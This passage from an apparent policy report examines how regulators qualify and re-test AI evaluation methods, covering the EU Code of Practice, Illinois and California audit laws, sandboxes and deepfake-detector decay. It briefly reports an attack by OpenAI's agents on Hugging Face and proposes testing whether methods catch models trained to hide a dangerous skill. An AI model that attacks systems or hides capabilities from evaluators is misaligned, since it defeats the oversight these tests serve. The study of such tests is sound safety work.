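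PathAI trained AIM-NASH on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, covering over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. In a validation study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, researchers compared expert pathologists who used the tool with those who did not, taking a consensus of pathologists as the correct answer. The tool gave more consistent results than manual scoring. Pathologists who used it were more accurate on inflammation and swollen cells, and no worse, within the agreed margin, on fat and scarring.

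The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified AIM-NASH in March 2025 after consulting the public on a draft opinion. It accepted that one pathologist who checks the tool's readings can measure the disease with less variation than the usual consensus of three pathologists. In December 2025, AIM-NASH became the first AI tool the FDA had qualified for drug development. American law divides qualification into a letter of intent, a qualification plan and a full package of evidence, so the FDA can object to a weak study design before the applicant pays for the study.

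Both decisions cover the use of AIM-NASH only in clinical trials, not in diagnosing ordinary patients, and a pathologist remains responsible for every reading. The EMA qualified a fixed version of the model, so a major change would need a new assessment. The FDA can withdraw or modify a qualification if new information casts doubt on it.

The evidence also has limits, since several of the study's authors worked for PathAI and agreement with a panel of pathologists is not the same as predicting which patients will get worse. The required human check is also less reassuring if pathologists get used to clicking "accept". But the study compared people using the tool with people not using it, on known cases and with margins, which none of the sandbox trials above did.

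AI regulators could use the same procedure to qualify test methods. A regulator might qualify version 3 of a set of questions for one purpose, such as finding wrong answers about fees in English-language bank chatbots. Any bank could then use its chatbot's results as evidence for that purpose, but not as evidence that the chatbot was safe for children. This would make clear what the method was good for, which general praise in an exit report can't do.

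The comparison is weaker for safeguards against people who adapt. Researchers can test a liver tool on stored biopsies from finished trials without affecting anyone's treatment, but forgers change their methods to fool the software. Qualification therefore suits test methods for ordinary errors, like wrong answers about fees, better than it suits these safeguards. A regulator may still need a sandbox to find out how the safeguards work in use.

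### Publishing the results

Firms have good reason not to publish everything, because a competitor could copy their methods and an attacker could use a detailed account of a failure. Article 78 of the AI Act addresses both risks by requiring authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and public security.

For projects that reuse personal data in the public interest, Article 59 requires the authority to publish a short summary of the project, its objectives and its expected results. It doesn't require the actual results, which go into an exit report that the company can refuse to have published. For example, a reader could learn that a hospital expected its filter to stop 99% of dangerous advice without ever learning that it stopped 80%.

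Publishing a miss rate rarely reveals a trade secret. A competitor can't rebuild the bank's software from knowing that it missed nine of 300 forgeries. PathAI published its tool's performance without disclosing the model, and American law requires the FDA to publish its qualification decisions and summaries of its reviews while protecting trade secrets. A firm that wants the public to rely on its method can reasonably be expected to reveal how often the method fails. The AI Act lets the regulator and the firm agree to publish the exit report, so a regulator can make disclosure a condition of entry. Some firms will stay away, but those with a product worth approving should find this condition acceptable.

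Test questions are a harder case, because developers can tune their systems to published questions. But keeping the questions secret forever would make errors harder to find, since outsiders found many of the errors in public AI tests by reading the questions. The test's owner could let independent auditors see the full set under a duty of confidence, and publish each batch of questions after retiring it.

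Security also justifies delaying disclosure more often than it justifies permanent secrecy. The public can learn at once that a safeguard failed, how often, and which customers should take care. The people who run affected systems need the technical details immediately, while everyone else can wait until the fault has been repaired. The sandbox plan should set a deadline for publishing those details, perhaps 90 days after the authority learns of the failure, and allow an extension only if the authority gives its reasons. Without a deadline, the firm responsible for the repair would also control when the public gets the details.

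## Frontier models: rules that leave the test method open

For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, lawmakers ask for a result or for the best current practice and let the developer choose the test. For example, none of the EU and American rules discussed below specify how a developer must test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A bank, by contrast, needs permission to replace its employee with software because the law specifies the employee's check.

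A developer can therefore use a new test method immediately, without asking anyone to waive a rule. But because the method isn't approved, the developer must be ready to defend both its choice of test and how it ran the test.

Leaving the test method open avoids writing a flawed or outdated test into law. Audits in 2026 found serious errors in three prominent AI tests, and models improve so quickly that a set of questions named in a statute might become too easy long before the statute is amended. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist, so most of the detail is in a code of practice.

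### What the EU's Code asks of a model evaluation

The rules on testing are in the Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU. The chapter's chairs said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

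Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Under Measure 3.2, signatories must conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" with methods that suit the model and the risk. Examples include question sets, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model), human uplift studies (which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help), and model organisms (models deliberately given a fault). None of these methods is compulsory, but every signatory must do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

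An evaluation must also be accurate in its own setting, be a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and be reproducible by others. Samwald and colleagues suggest how a developer might show this, such as by using large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data, but they set no sample size or maximum miss rate. Two developers could therefore run tests of very different strength and both argue that they had met the standard.

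Developers must also try hard to bring out what the model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires methods that match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. If testers give the model one attempt at a cyberattack and no tools, while criminals would give it 100 attempts and a full toolkit, the model will look safer than it is.

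Qualified outside evaluators must normally assess the model too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives two exceptions: the model has already been shown to be comparably safe, or the developer could not find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it means a developer can be excused from outside testing because testers are scarce.

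### Using a different method

Recital (f), in the introductory part of the chapter, is the clause closest to an equivalence rule. It applies when a developer shows "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means that achieve greater efficiency". Signatories recognise that such an innovation advances the state of the art and deserves consideration for wider adoption.

The wording is oddly narrow, because a better but more expensive method doesn't achieve greater efficiency. Such a method is still allowed, since Measure 3.2 requires "at least" the state of the art, and more innovative methods count as appropriate under the glossary. Recital (a) also allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

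Showing that a new method achieves an equal outcome is harder. Suppose a developer wants to replace a six-week uplift study on biological weapons with an automated test that takes a day. The outcome that matters is whether anyone uses the model to make a weapon, which can't be safely measured directly. The developer can only show that the automated test gives the same results as the old study, which may itself be wrong. The developer also has an incentive to favor the new test because it would save five weeks or more, so the AI Office should ask for more than a few matching results.

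Samwald and colleagues were more specific about safeguards against model theft. The Code lists security measures, and a developer that departs from one must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in its report to the AI Office. This ordinary equivalence requirement works because there is a list of measures to depart from, but the Code has no such list for model evaluations.

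### Who judges the claim

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, judges the developer's claim first. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for new models and a year later for older ones, as Hill reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). These powers include demanding information, gaining access to a model and ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that disagrees with a decision can go to the EU courts. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on an alternative test method yet.

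A developer that hasn't signed the Code can show compliance in another way, which the Commission also assesses. Signing gives more certainty, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Code doesn't require a developer to announce a new test method before using it. The AI Office may get its first indication of the method from the developer's safety framework, a general description of how the developer manages risks. The framework must be final at least two weeks before launch, and the developer then has five business days to share it. The model report, due by launch, describes the method in full. A developer acting in good faith may send this report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter interim report, which need not describe the evaluations in detail. The AI Office might not learn how a new test works until three weeks after the public starts using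 the model.

In the model report, the developer must explain how it ran and scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples may reveal a badly worded question, but they are too few to estimate the error rate well. If the scoring is wrong in 10% of cases, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will be a wrongly scored case. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a method is new.

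An old method doesn't stay acceptable indefinitely under the Code, which is one of the Code's best features. Measure 7.6 requires developers to update the model report if they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and a material improvement in evaluation methods can be such a reason. The chapter's chairs also asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance as new developments arise.

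However, the Code's glossary defines best practice partly by what the developers of these models accept, and the state of the art as what goes beyond best practice. Perhaps a dozen companies develop such models, so these definitions give a small group a lot of influence over how strictly their own models are tested. The AI Office at least chairs the signatories' taskforce, which aims to have the Code applied coherently.

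### Audits in Illinois

Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and must have technical expertise in safety.

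According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have written such standards for independence, evidence and record-keeping, but these don't cover how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry.

The Act does not appear to require approval of the auditor's method or notice of a new one. In practice, the developer judges the method first by choosing the auditor, and the attorney general could challenge it later by suing the developer.

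The state may also find it hard to examine the test method. Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor is entitled to unredacted material, but DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. Officials receive a redacted version, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Developers may want to redact the test descriptions in particular.

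This kind of audit also checks only whether a developer followed its published framework. If the framework includes a test for biological risks, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and acted on the result, but that finding could be accurate even if the test misses a third of dangerous models.

### Approving testers in California

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, comes closer to having officials look at methods. It requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a way to designate "independent verification organizations" by 2028. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency then decides whether each applicant is competent and independent, and can later suspend or end the designation.

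The agency therefore sees the methods before it designates a tester. But it designates the tester rather than its methods, and the minimum criteria don't include whether those methods catch dangerous models. The agency may add criteria, so it could ask for evidence of this.

A designated organisation reports changes to its methods once a year, starting no earlier than 12 months after designation. If it is designated in March 2028 and adopts a new test in April, the agency might not hear about the change until March 2029. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the Act is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

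A companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the same agency from 2029 and file a standard operating procedure, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The procedure must list the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of the auditor's methods. An auditor who makes no such claims does not have to provide this basis, even though that auditor's clients most need the information.

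Registered auditors have 90 days to report a change that makes their published information materially inaccurate or incomplete. This is the clearest duty to report a new method in any of these arrangements, but auditors give notice after the change, and the agency has no set period in which to object. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The agency can investigate a complaint and remove an auditor from the register, but registration is not an endorsement.

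### The White House accord

The federal arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all.

The outside evaluator assesses whether a company's controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A filter designed to block 500 dangerous phrases would meet this standard even if it let through everything phrased differently.

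Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no single testing methodology and creates no government-appointed auditor. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Nobody outside the companies is responsible for rejecting poor methods, and the companies don't have to tell anyone about new ones. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the document is one page long and that the president described the approach as "self-policing". A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which may lead to firmer rules.

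The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June. It has kept the framework confidential, so outsiders can't tell which tests it trusts. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others urged the president to publish the framework (ARI, 2026).

| Arrangement | Who chooses the test or audit method | Who can find it inadequate | When an authority hears of a new method |
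|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer and its outside evaluators | AI Office, subject to the EU courts | In the model report, up to 15 business days after launch |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor, whom the developer hires | Attorney general, by suing the developer | No specific duty found |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisation | Government Operations Agency | On application, then yearly |
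| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor | Government Operations Agency, after a complaint | On registration, then within 90 days of a material change |
| White House accord | Company and its auditor or evaluator | Nobody outside the company | No duty |

### Whether a sandbox would help

Nobody appears to have proposed a sandbox specifically for frontier test methods, so most of the arguments have to come from related debates. Because the rules prescribe no test that could be waived, such a sandbox would be mostly advisory, and its value would lie in the evidence it produced.

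The best argument for a sandbox is that the regulator would see a method before having to rely on it. California's legislature accepted this reasoning when it required applicants under SB 813 to disclose their methods. In the EU, a developer could bring its one-day test to the AI Office some months before the next launch and run it alongside the six-week study. Researchers could train 20 copies of a small model to hide a dangerous skill and mix them with 20 ordinary copies. Testers who didn't know which was which would then apply both methods. Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own, so failing the trial would be stronger evidence against a method than passing would be in its favor.

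Legal protection for testers is a weaker reason for a sandbox. The UK government used it to justify the defence for people who test image models. Signatories of the EU Code already promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators they give access to a released model, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. They also agree not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The promise not to retaliate doesn't bind prosecutors or third parties, but neither would a sandbox agreement with the AI Office. Protection from prosecution needs legislation like the UK's, with or without a sandbox.

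A fair criticism of outside testing is that developers know far more than the people checking them and often supply the resources for the checks. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave it to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A regulator with a small budget would be at least as dependent on developers. But it would know even less without a sandbox, so this is mainly a reason to give the regulator money and its own experts.

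A more serious danger is that an official trial lends credibility to a weak test. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal, saying that a registry without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its concern is reasonable. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements. Investors trust those statements partly because accountants have agreed on how to prepare and check them, but AI testers have no comparable agreement yet.

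California's legislature reduced this danger in SB 813. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes an earlier version that might have protected developers from liability when a certified model caused harm. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient tester. Under the final Act, a court or regulator may consider an audit but doesn't have to accept it, and a sandbox result should carry no more weight than that.

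Approving a method too early could also keep out better ones. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, praised the Code for leaving room for innovation by focusing on outcomes. If the AI Office declared the one-day test sufficient, every developer would have a reason to adopt it and little reason to pay for a stricter one.

A sandbox can avoid most of this if it ends with a published comparison rather than an approval. The AI Office could report that the one-day test found 14 of the 20 faulty copies and the six-week study found 17, and name the model versions involved. Other developers could then use the quick test for routine updates and keep the longer study for new models. The comparison should also expire, perhaps after 12 months, and nobody could cite it after that without repeating the trial on current models.

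## Whether results stay valid when threats change

A trial tests a method against current threats, but the method will face later ones after it is approved. If a bank tests its identity check from January to June and the regulator approves it in September, the evidence covers only forgers active in those six months. The following year, the bank will be using the software against forgers whose techniques may have changed. Car crash tests have much less of this problem because hazards such as concrete walls stay the same from year to year.

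If the trial included ten times as many attacks, the regulator would know the spring miss rate much more precisely, but would still know little about the miss rate the following spring.

### Better tools, adaptation and changed systems

Results go out of date when attackers get better tools, when attackers adapt to a safeguard that many firms have adopted, or when developers change the AI system that the method checks or protects.

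Better video generators improve fakes everywhere, so they weaken a safeguard even if no forger knows about it. Developers of the most capable models can block dangerous requests and ban abusive users, but other developers soon publish models with similar abilities as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, compared open and closed models on 70 cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the open models did as well as closed models from four or five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, although the institute doesn't claim that open models will match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. If the gap stays at about four months, an ability that only closed models have at the start of a six-month trial will be available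 in open models before the trial ends.

Forgers may also study the bank's software in particular, but only if it pays. Suppose a criminal group would have to spend €200,000 to find a reliable way to fool it, and each fraudulent account brings in €2,000. If one bank is trying out the software, the group might open 20 extra accounts before somebody notices. Those accounts would bring in only €40,000, so the group leaves the software alone. If 40 banks adopt the software after approval, the same weakness is worth €1.6 million, and the miss rate would rise because of the approval itself.

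A small trial can't show whether results will stay valid when threats change, because it gives attackers little reason to adapt. Someone may even have found a weakness already and kept it secret, because they can earn more from it once the other 39 banks have switched. The regulator can pay testers to adapt their attacks, but the testers' budget should reflect what a weakness would be worth after approval, which in this example is 40 times its value during the trial.

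The AI system itself can change while its name stays the same. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In three of ten attempts, the later version solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had solved before. A certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions unless it specified which one the testers had used.

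A test method can become outdated the first time it is used. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. But "It was solved the first time we used it", the institute said in a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

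The two newer models completed all 23 runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error had given the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Even so, the simulation in its present form can no longer show whether the next model is more capable than these two.

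This kind of ageing is inconvenient in a test of dangerous abilities, which still flags dangerous models but can't rank them, and it is worse in a safety test. If every new chatbot passes the same 500 questions, the regulator can't tell from the pass rate alone whether all the chatbots have become safe or the questions no longer reveal their faults.

### How many months a result lasts

A simple model shows how quickly time can run out. Suppose that the miss rate starts at m and doubles every D months. It stays below a limit L for

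D × log₂(L/m) months.

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from m to L. With a starting miss rate of 0.5%, a limit of 2% and a doubling time of six months, there are two doublings, so the method stays within the limit for 12 months from the start of the trial. If the trial takes six months and the regulator needs another three to decide, the public gets three months of use before the miss rate exceeds the limit.

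The trial and decision together take nine months, and the limit is again 2%. The table shows how many months then remain before the method exceeds the limit. A negative number means the method exceeded it before the regulator decided.

| Starting miss rate | Doubles every 3 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.5% | −3 | 3 | 15 |
| 1% | −6 | −3 | 3 |

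Halving the starting miss rate keeps a result valid for only one more doubling time. When threats change quickly, even a much better method adds little time, and the regulator gains more by deciding faster.

The regulator also doesn't know the starting miss rate exactly. A test of 300 independent attacks without a miss supports only a rate below 1%, so a cautious regulator would have to use the bottom row, where a doubling time of six months leaves no time in which the result is still valid.

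Reporting a single average for the whole trial makes this problem worse. If the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 1% over six months, the average will be about 0.7%. By the day of the decision, the true rate will be 1.4%, twice the reported figure. The firm should therefore report results by month, but a bank that plants 100 forgeries a month will usually see at most one miss, which is far too few to reveal a doubling.

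The doubling time is easier to estimate from tools of different ages. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes AI-GenBench, a benchmark that orders 36 generative models from 2017 to 2024 by release date, so that researchers can train a detector on the older ones and test it on the newer ones. Before its trial starts, a firm could similarly test last year's version of its software on both last year's forgeries and today's, which would give it a rough idea of how fast its product becomes outdated.

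Constant doubling is an assumption. A miss rate can't double forever, since it can't exceed 100%, and it can fall when the developer improves the software. It may also stay flat for a year and then jump when a new tool comes out. The formula is useful for checking whether a timetable makes sense, but not for predicting the month in which a method will fail.

### Trial length and the growth of capability

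The AI Security Institute has measured how fast one kind of threat is growing. Like METR, it estimates time horizons (the length of task that models can complete), but for cybersecurity tasks and with an 80% success rate. In February 2026 it estimated that these time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar approach with ten professional security experts, but with a 50% success rate. It estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If each rate stayed constant, task length would grow as follows during a trial.

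| Estimate | Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1-fold | 4.3-fold | 19-fold |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |

It hardly matters which of the institute's two estimates is right for a six-month trial, but they differ by a factor of four for a two-year trial, which several sandbox schemes allow. The institute's February figure was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But two newer models then did much better than either trend predicted, and the institute says its curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

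These numbers measure capability, not harm. A 34-fold increase in task length doesn't mean 34 times as many successful attacks, or that an identity check will miss 34 times as many forgers. The institute's simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the models in the Zero Energy test had their cyber safeguards disabled. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into a well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

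Capability can still matter a great deal to a particular safeguard. For example, defeating a bank's login system might take a skilled attacker eight hours, while the best model available when the trial starts might manage only two-hour tasks. Automated attacks would never succeed in the trial. After two more doublings, or about nine months at the February rate, a model could complete the whole attack. The miss rate against automated attacks would then jump from almost zero, at about the time the regulator announced its decision.

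The measurements have also become less useful as models have improved. To keep results comparable, the institute limits how much text a model can process in each task. Without this limit, the latest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon for them. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models.

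### What happened to deepfake detectors

The best evidence on how quickly safeguards lose effectiveness comes from deepfake detectors. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute in London used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and faked webcam videos. The first version dates from 2024, and the second, from April 2025, features different people and newer forgery tools. The researchers trained the same type of detector on each version and tested each detector on both.

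| Trained on | Tested on | Fakes missed | Real videos flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 videos | 2024 videos | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2024 videos | 2025 videos | 35.8% | 4.2% |
| 2025 videos | 2025 videos | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2025 videos | 2024 videos | 2.2% | 24.2% |

A detector missed about one in 80 fakes in an older collection and more than one in three in a newer one. Richings and colleagues attribute this to six months of progress in forgery, though the dates of the two collections suggest about eight months. If the miss rate grew by a constant percentage each week, it doubled every five to seven weeks.

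It was probably uneven. About half of the fakes in the 2025 test were avatars, which are videos generated from a single photograph, and the 2024 collection had none. The old detector was therefore tested on a new kind of fake as well as better versions of familiar ones.

The old detector also remained somewhat useful. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, fell from 99.7% to 90.2%, where 50% is no better than guessing. That is a much smaller drop than the miss rate suggests. Most of the new fakes still scored higher than real videos, but many no longer scored high enough to trigger an alarm. A lower alarm threshold would have caught more of them.

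The third row of the table is evidence that safeguards can improve too. The retrained detector did slightly better against 2025 fakes than its predecessor did against 2024 fakes, and it raised far fewer false alarms. The attackers' advantage was temporary, since the same method worked again after retraining on recent examples.

The last row shows why an update needs its own test. The retrained detector flagged almost a quarter of the real videos in the older collection as fake. A bank that checked only for missed fakes would have installed it and turned away thousands of honest customers.

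Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, found an even larger drop. They tested nine recent detectors, all trained on a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. The detectors' AUROC ranged from 76% to 94% on a set of face swaps and talking faces published in 2025. The researchers then made 2,420 fakes of people speaking in public, using seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. On these fakes and 271 real videos, the detectors' AUROC ranged from 44% to 70%.

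This comparison is harsher than a fair test, because the detectors were trained on face manipulations from seven years earlier, while the new generators create the whole scene. It still shows what can happen if a regulator approves a detector once and nobody retrains it.

Averages also hid large differences between video generators. One detector scored 93% on videos from Wan 2.2 but 27% on videos from Veo 3.1. A score below 50% means the detector usually rated real videos as more suspicious than fake ones. A forger needs only one generator whose videos evade detection, so the regulator should look at the worst result as well as the average.

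Shykula and colleagues then retrained their best detector on clips from just one of the new generators. Its AUROC on Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%, although it had never been trained on Veo videos. But on one group of videos from a third generator, LTX 2.3, it fell from 87% to 67%. When the researchers retrained the detector on clips from LTX 2.3 instead, its average across all the generators got worse. More recent data usually help, but a particular update may not.

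Some researchers doubt that age itself is the problem. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examines how well a detector's stated confidence matches its real accuracy on 21 forgery tools from 2016 to 2024. Newer tools tended to be harder, but release date had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for how well the detector spotted each tool's fakes. On face swaps, which the detector handled well, its confidence remained fairly accurate for tools from 2016 to 2023. A moderate effect could easily have gone undetected with only 21 tools, and the study measured confidence, not how many fakes the detector missed. Still, the results fit the other findings. Detectors seem to fail mainly when a new kind of fake arrives, so dates are only a rough guide to when they need another test.

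None of these studies measured how attackers adapt to detectors. The researchers made their fakes with general-purpose tools and did not design them to fool a particular detector, so a widely used detector could do worse than these figures suggest.

### Expiry dates

A regulator can make every approval lapse after a fixed period unless the firm produces new evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already treats some security evidence in roughly this way. In December 2026 it advised organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated, according to Engadget. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*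 (2026). By comparison, the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024 allows an independent body's certificate for a high-risk AI system to last four or five years.

A short expiry period can force a firm to run trials continuously. If a result lasts 12 months from the start of a trial, and the trial and decision together take nine months, the firm has to start its second trial in month three, while the first is still running.

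Renewal should require much less than the original trial. The first trial has to show whether the method works, how many honest customers it blocks and how employees deal with alarms. Most of this doesn't need repeating every year. A re-test can be a few weeks of new attacks, and if the plan already sets the pass mark, the regulator can decide within days.

If each attack costs €50 to prepare and run, a re-test with 1,540 attacks costs €77,000. A large bank can easily afford that, but a start-up with three customers might abandon a good safeguard because of the cost. The regulator could reduce each firm's bill by commissioning one set of attacks and using it on every firm's product. If ten firms split the cost and most of it lies in preparing the attacks, each would pay under €8,000.

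An expiry date can also force a bank back to a worse method. If the new method's approval lapses but the old method's doesn't, the bank must return to the old one, even though nobody may have measured its miss rate for years. The regulator should at least compare the two methods before letting an approval lapse.

### Re-testing after set events

A retest scheduled for a fixed date may come too late after a sudden change, so the sandbox plan can also list events after which the firm must test again, such as a new kind of forgery, a new version of the software or a rise in missed test forgeries. The list should also include adoption by more banks. If the software has to pass another test when the fifth bank adopts it, and again at the twentieth, the regulator has a chance to notice that forgers have adapted before all 40 banks depend on it.

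Too many re-test triggers would be as bad as none. The seven video generators in *DF26* came out within nine months, so requiring a full re-test after every major release would have meant one about every five or six weeks. A quick screen avoids most of this work. When the miss rate of the Turing Institute's detector rose from 1.3% to 36%, a sample of 20 new fakes would have produced about seven misses, compared with the one at most expected at the old rate. A screen that small can't detect a rise from 1% to 2%, so the firm still needs a full re-test on a fixed date to catch slow decline.

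*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* suggests a way to save even more work by estimating how well a detector works on a new tool before anyone labels which videos are fake. If this proves reliable outside the laboratory, a bank could use the estimate to decide when to run a screen. The estimate should not replace the screen, because the safeguard would then be used to assess itself.

The firm has an incentive to describe every update as minor. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, yet only the later one solved Cooling Tower. It is therefore safer to record every version automatically, give the regulator access to the record, and run the screen on each version, however the firm describes it.

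### Fresh tests kept secret

Developers can tune their software to known attacks, so each re-test needs new attacks that stay secret until the test ends. *DF26* restricts access to its videos for this reason, and researchers must apply and agree to terms of use.

New tests are expensive, and how long they last is partly luck. Zero Energy took five months to build and was too easy for the first two models of its generation. One way to make a test last longer is to include a wide range of difficulty. The security firm Irregular did this in a test on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on its hard ones from 17% to 39%, while neither model solved any of the challenges it calls elite. The test can still measure further progress. (The difficulty labels are rough, given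 that the older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.)

If every test case is new, the regulator can't tell whether a higher miss rate means that the safeguard has become less effective or that the test has become harder. Keeping perhaps a third of the old cases solves this, provided that they have stayed secret. If a filter still misses 1% of the old cases but misses 9% of the new ones, its overall miss rate has risen because the threats have changed, not because the filter has become worse.

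Honest testers also face restrictions that forgers ignore. *DF26* includes videos that the researchers bought through a commercial platform whose terms allow evaluation but not the training of detectors. It also leaves out fake official statements made with the commercial generators, to avoid breaching the platform's rules. A developer that follows such terms may be unable to train its detector on the fakes it will encounter. A regulator could negotiate an exception for approved safeguards, and generator companies would have good reason to agree if their tools were becoming known for fraud.

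### Approving outcomes, or changes agreed in advance

The law can also approve a result instead of a technique. It might require that any identity check miss no more than 2% of current forgeries and stop no more than 1% of honest customers. A bank could then replace its software without asking anyone, as long as the new software met both limits. This suits a field in which techniques change every few months. Buscemi and colleagues think that in EU sandboxes, metrics, thresholds and testing methods can't be fixed in advance because every project is different.

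However, somebody still has to measure the outcome with planted forgeries. The regulator must therefore approve a test method that defines what counts as a current forgery, and that method will also become outdated. Approving outcomes moves the problem from 40 banks to one test, which is an improvement if the regulator has the money to keep the test up to date. If it doesn't, all 40 banks can pass the test while missing far more forgeries than the limit allows.

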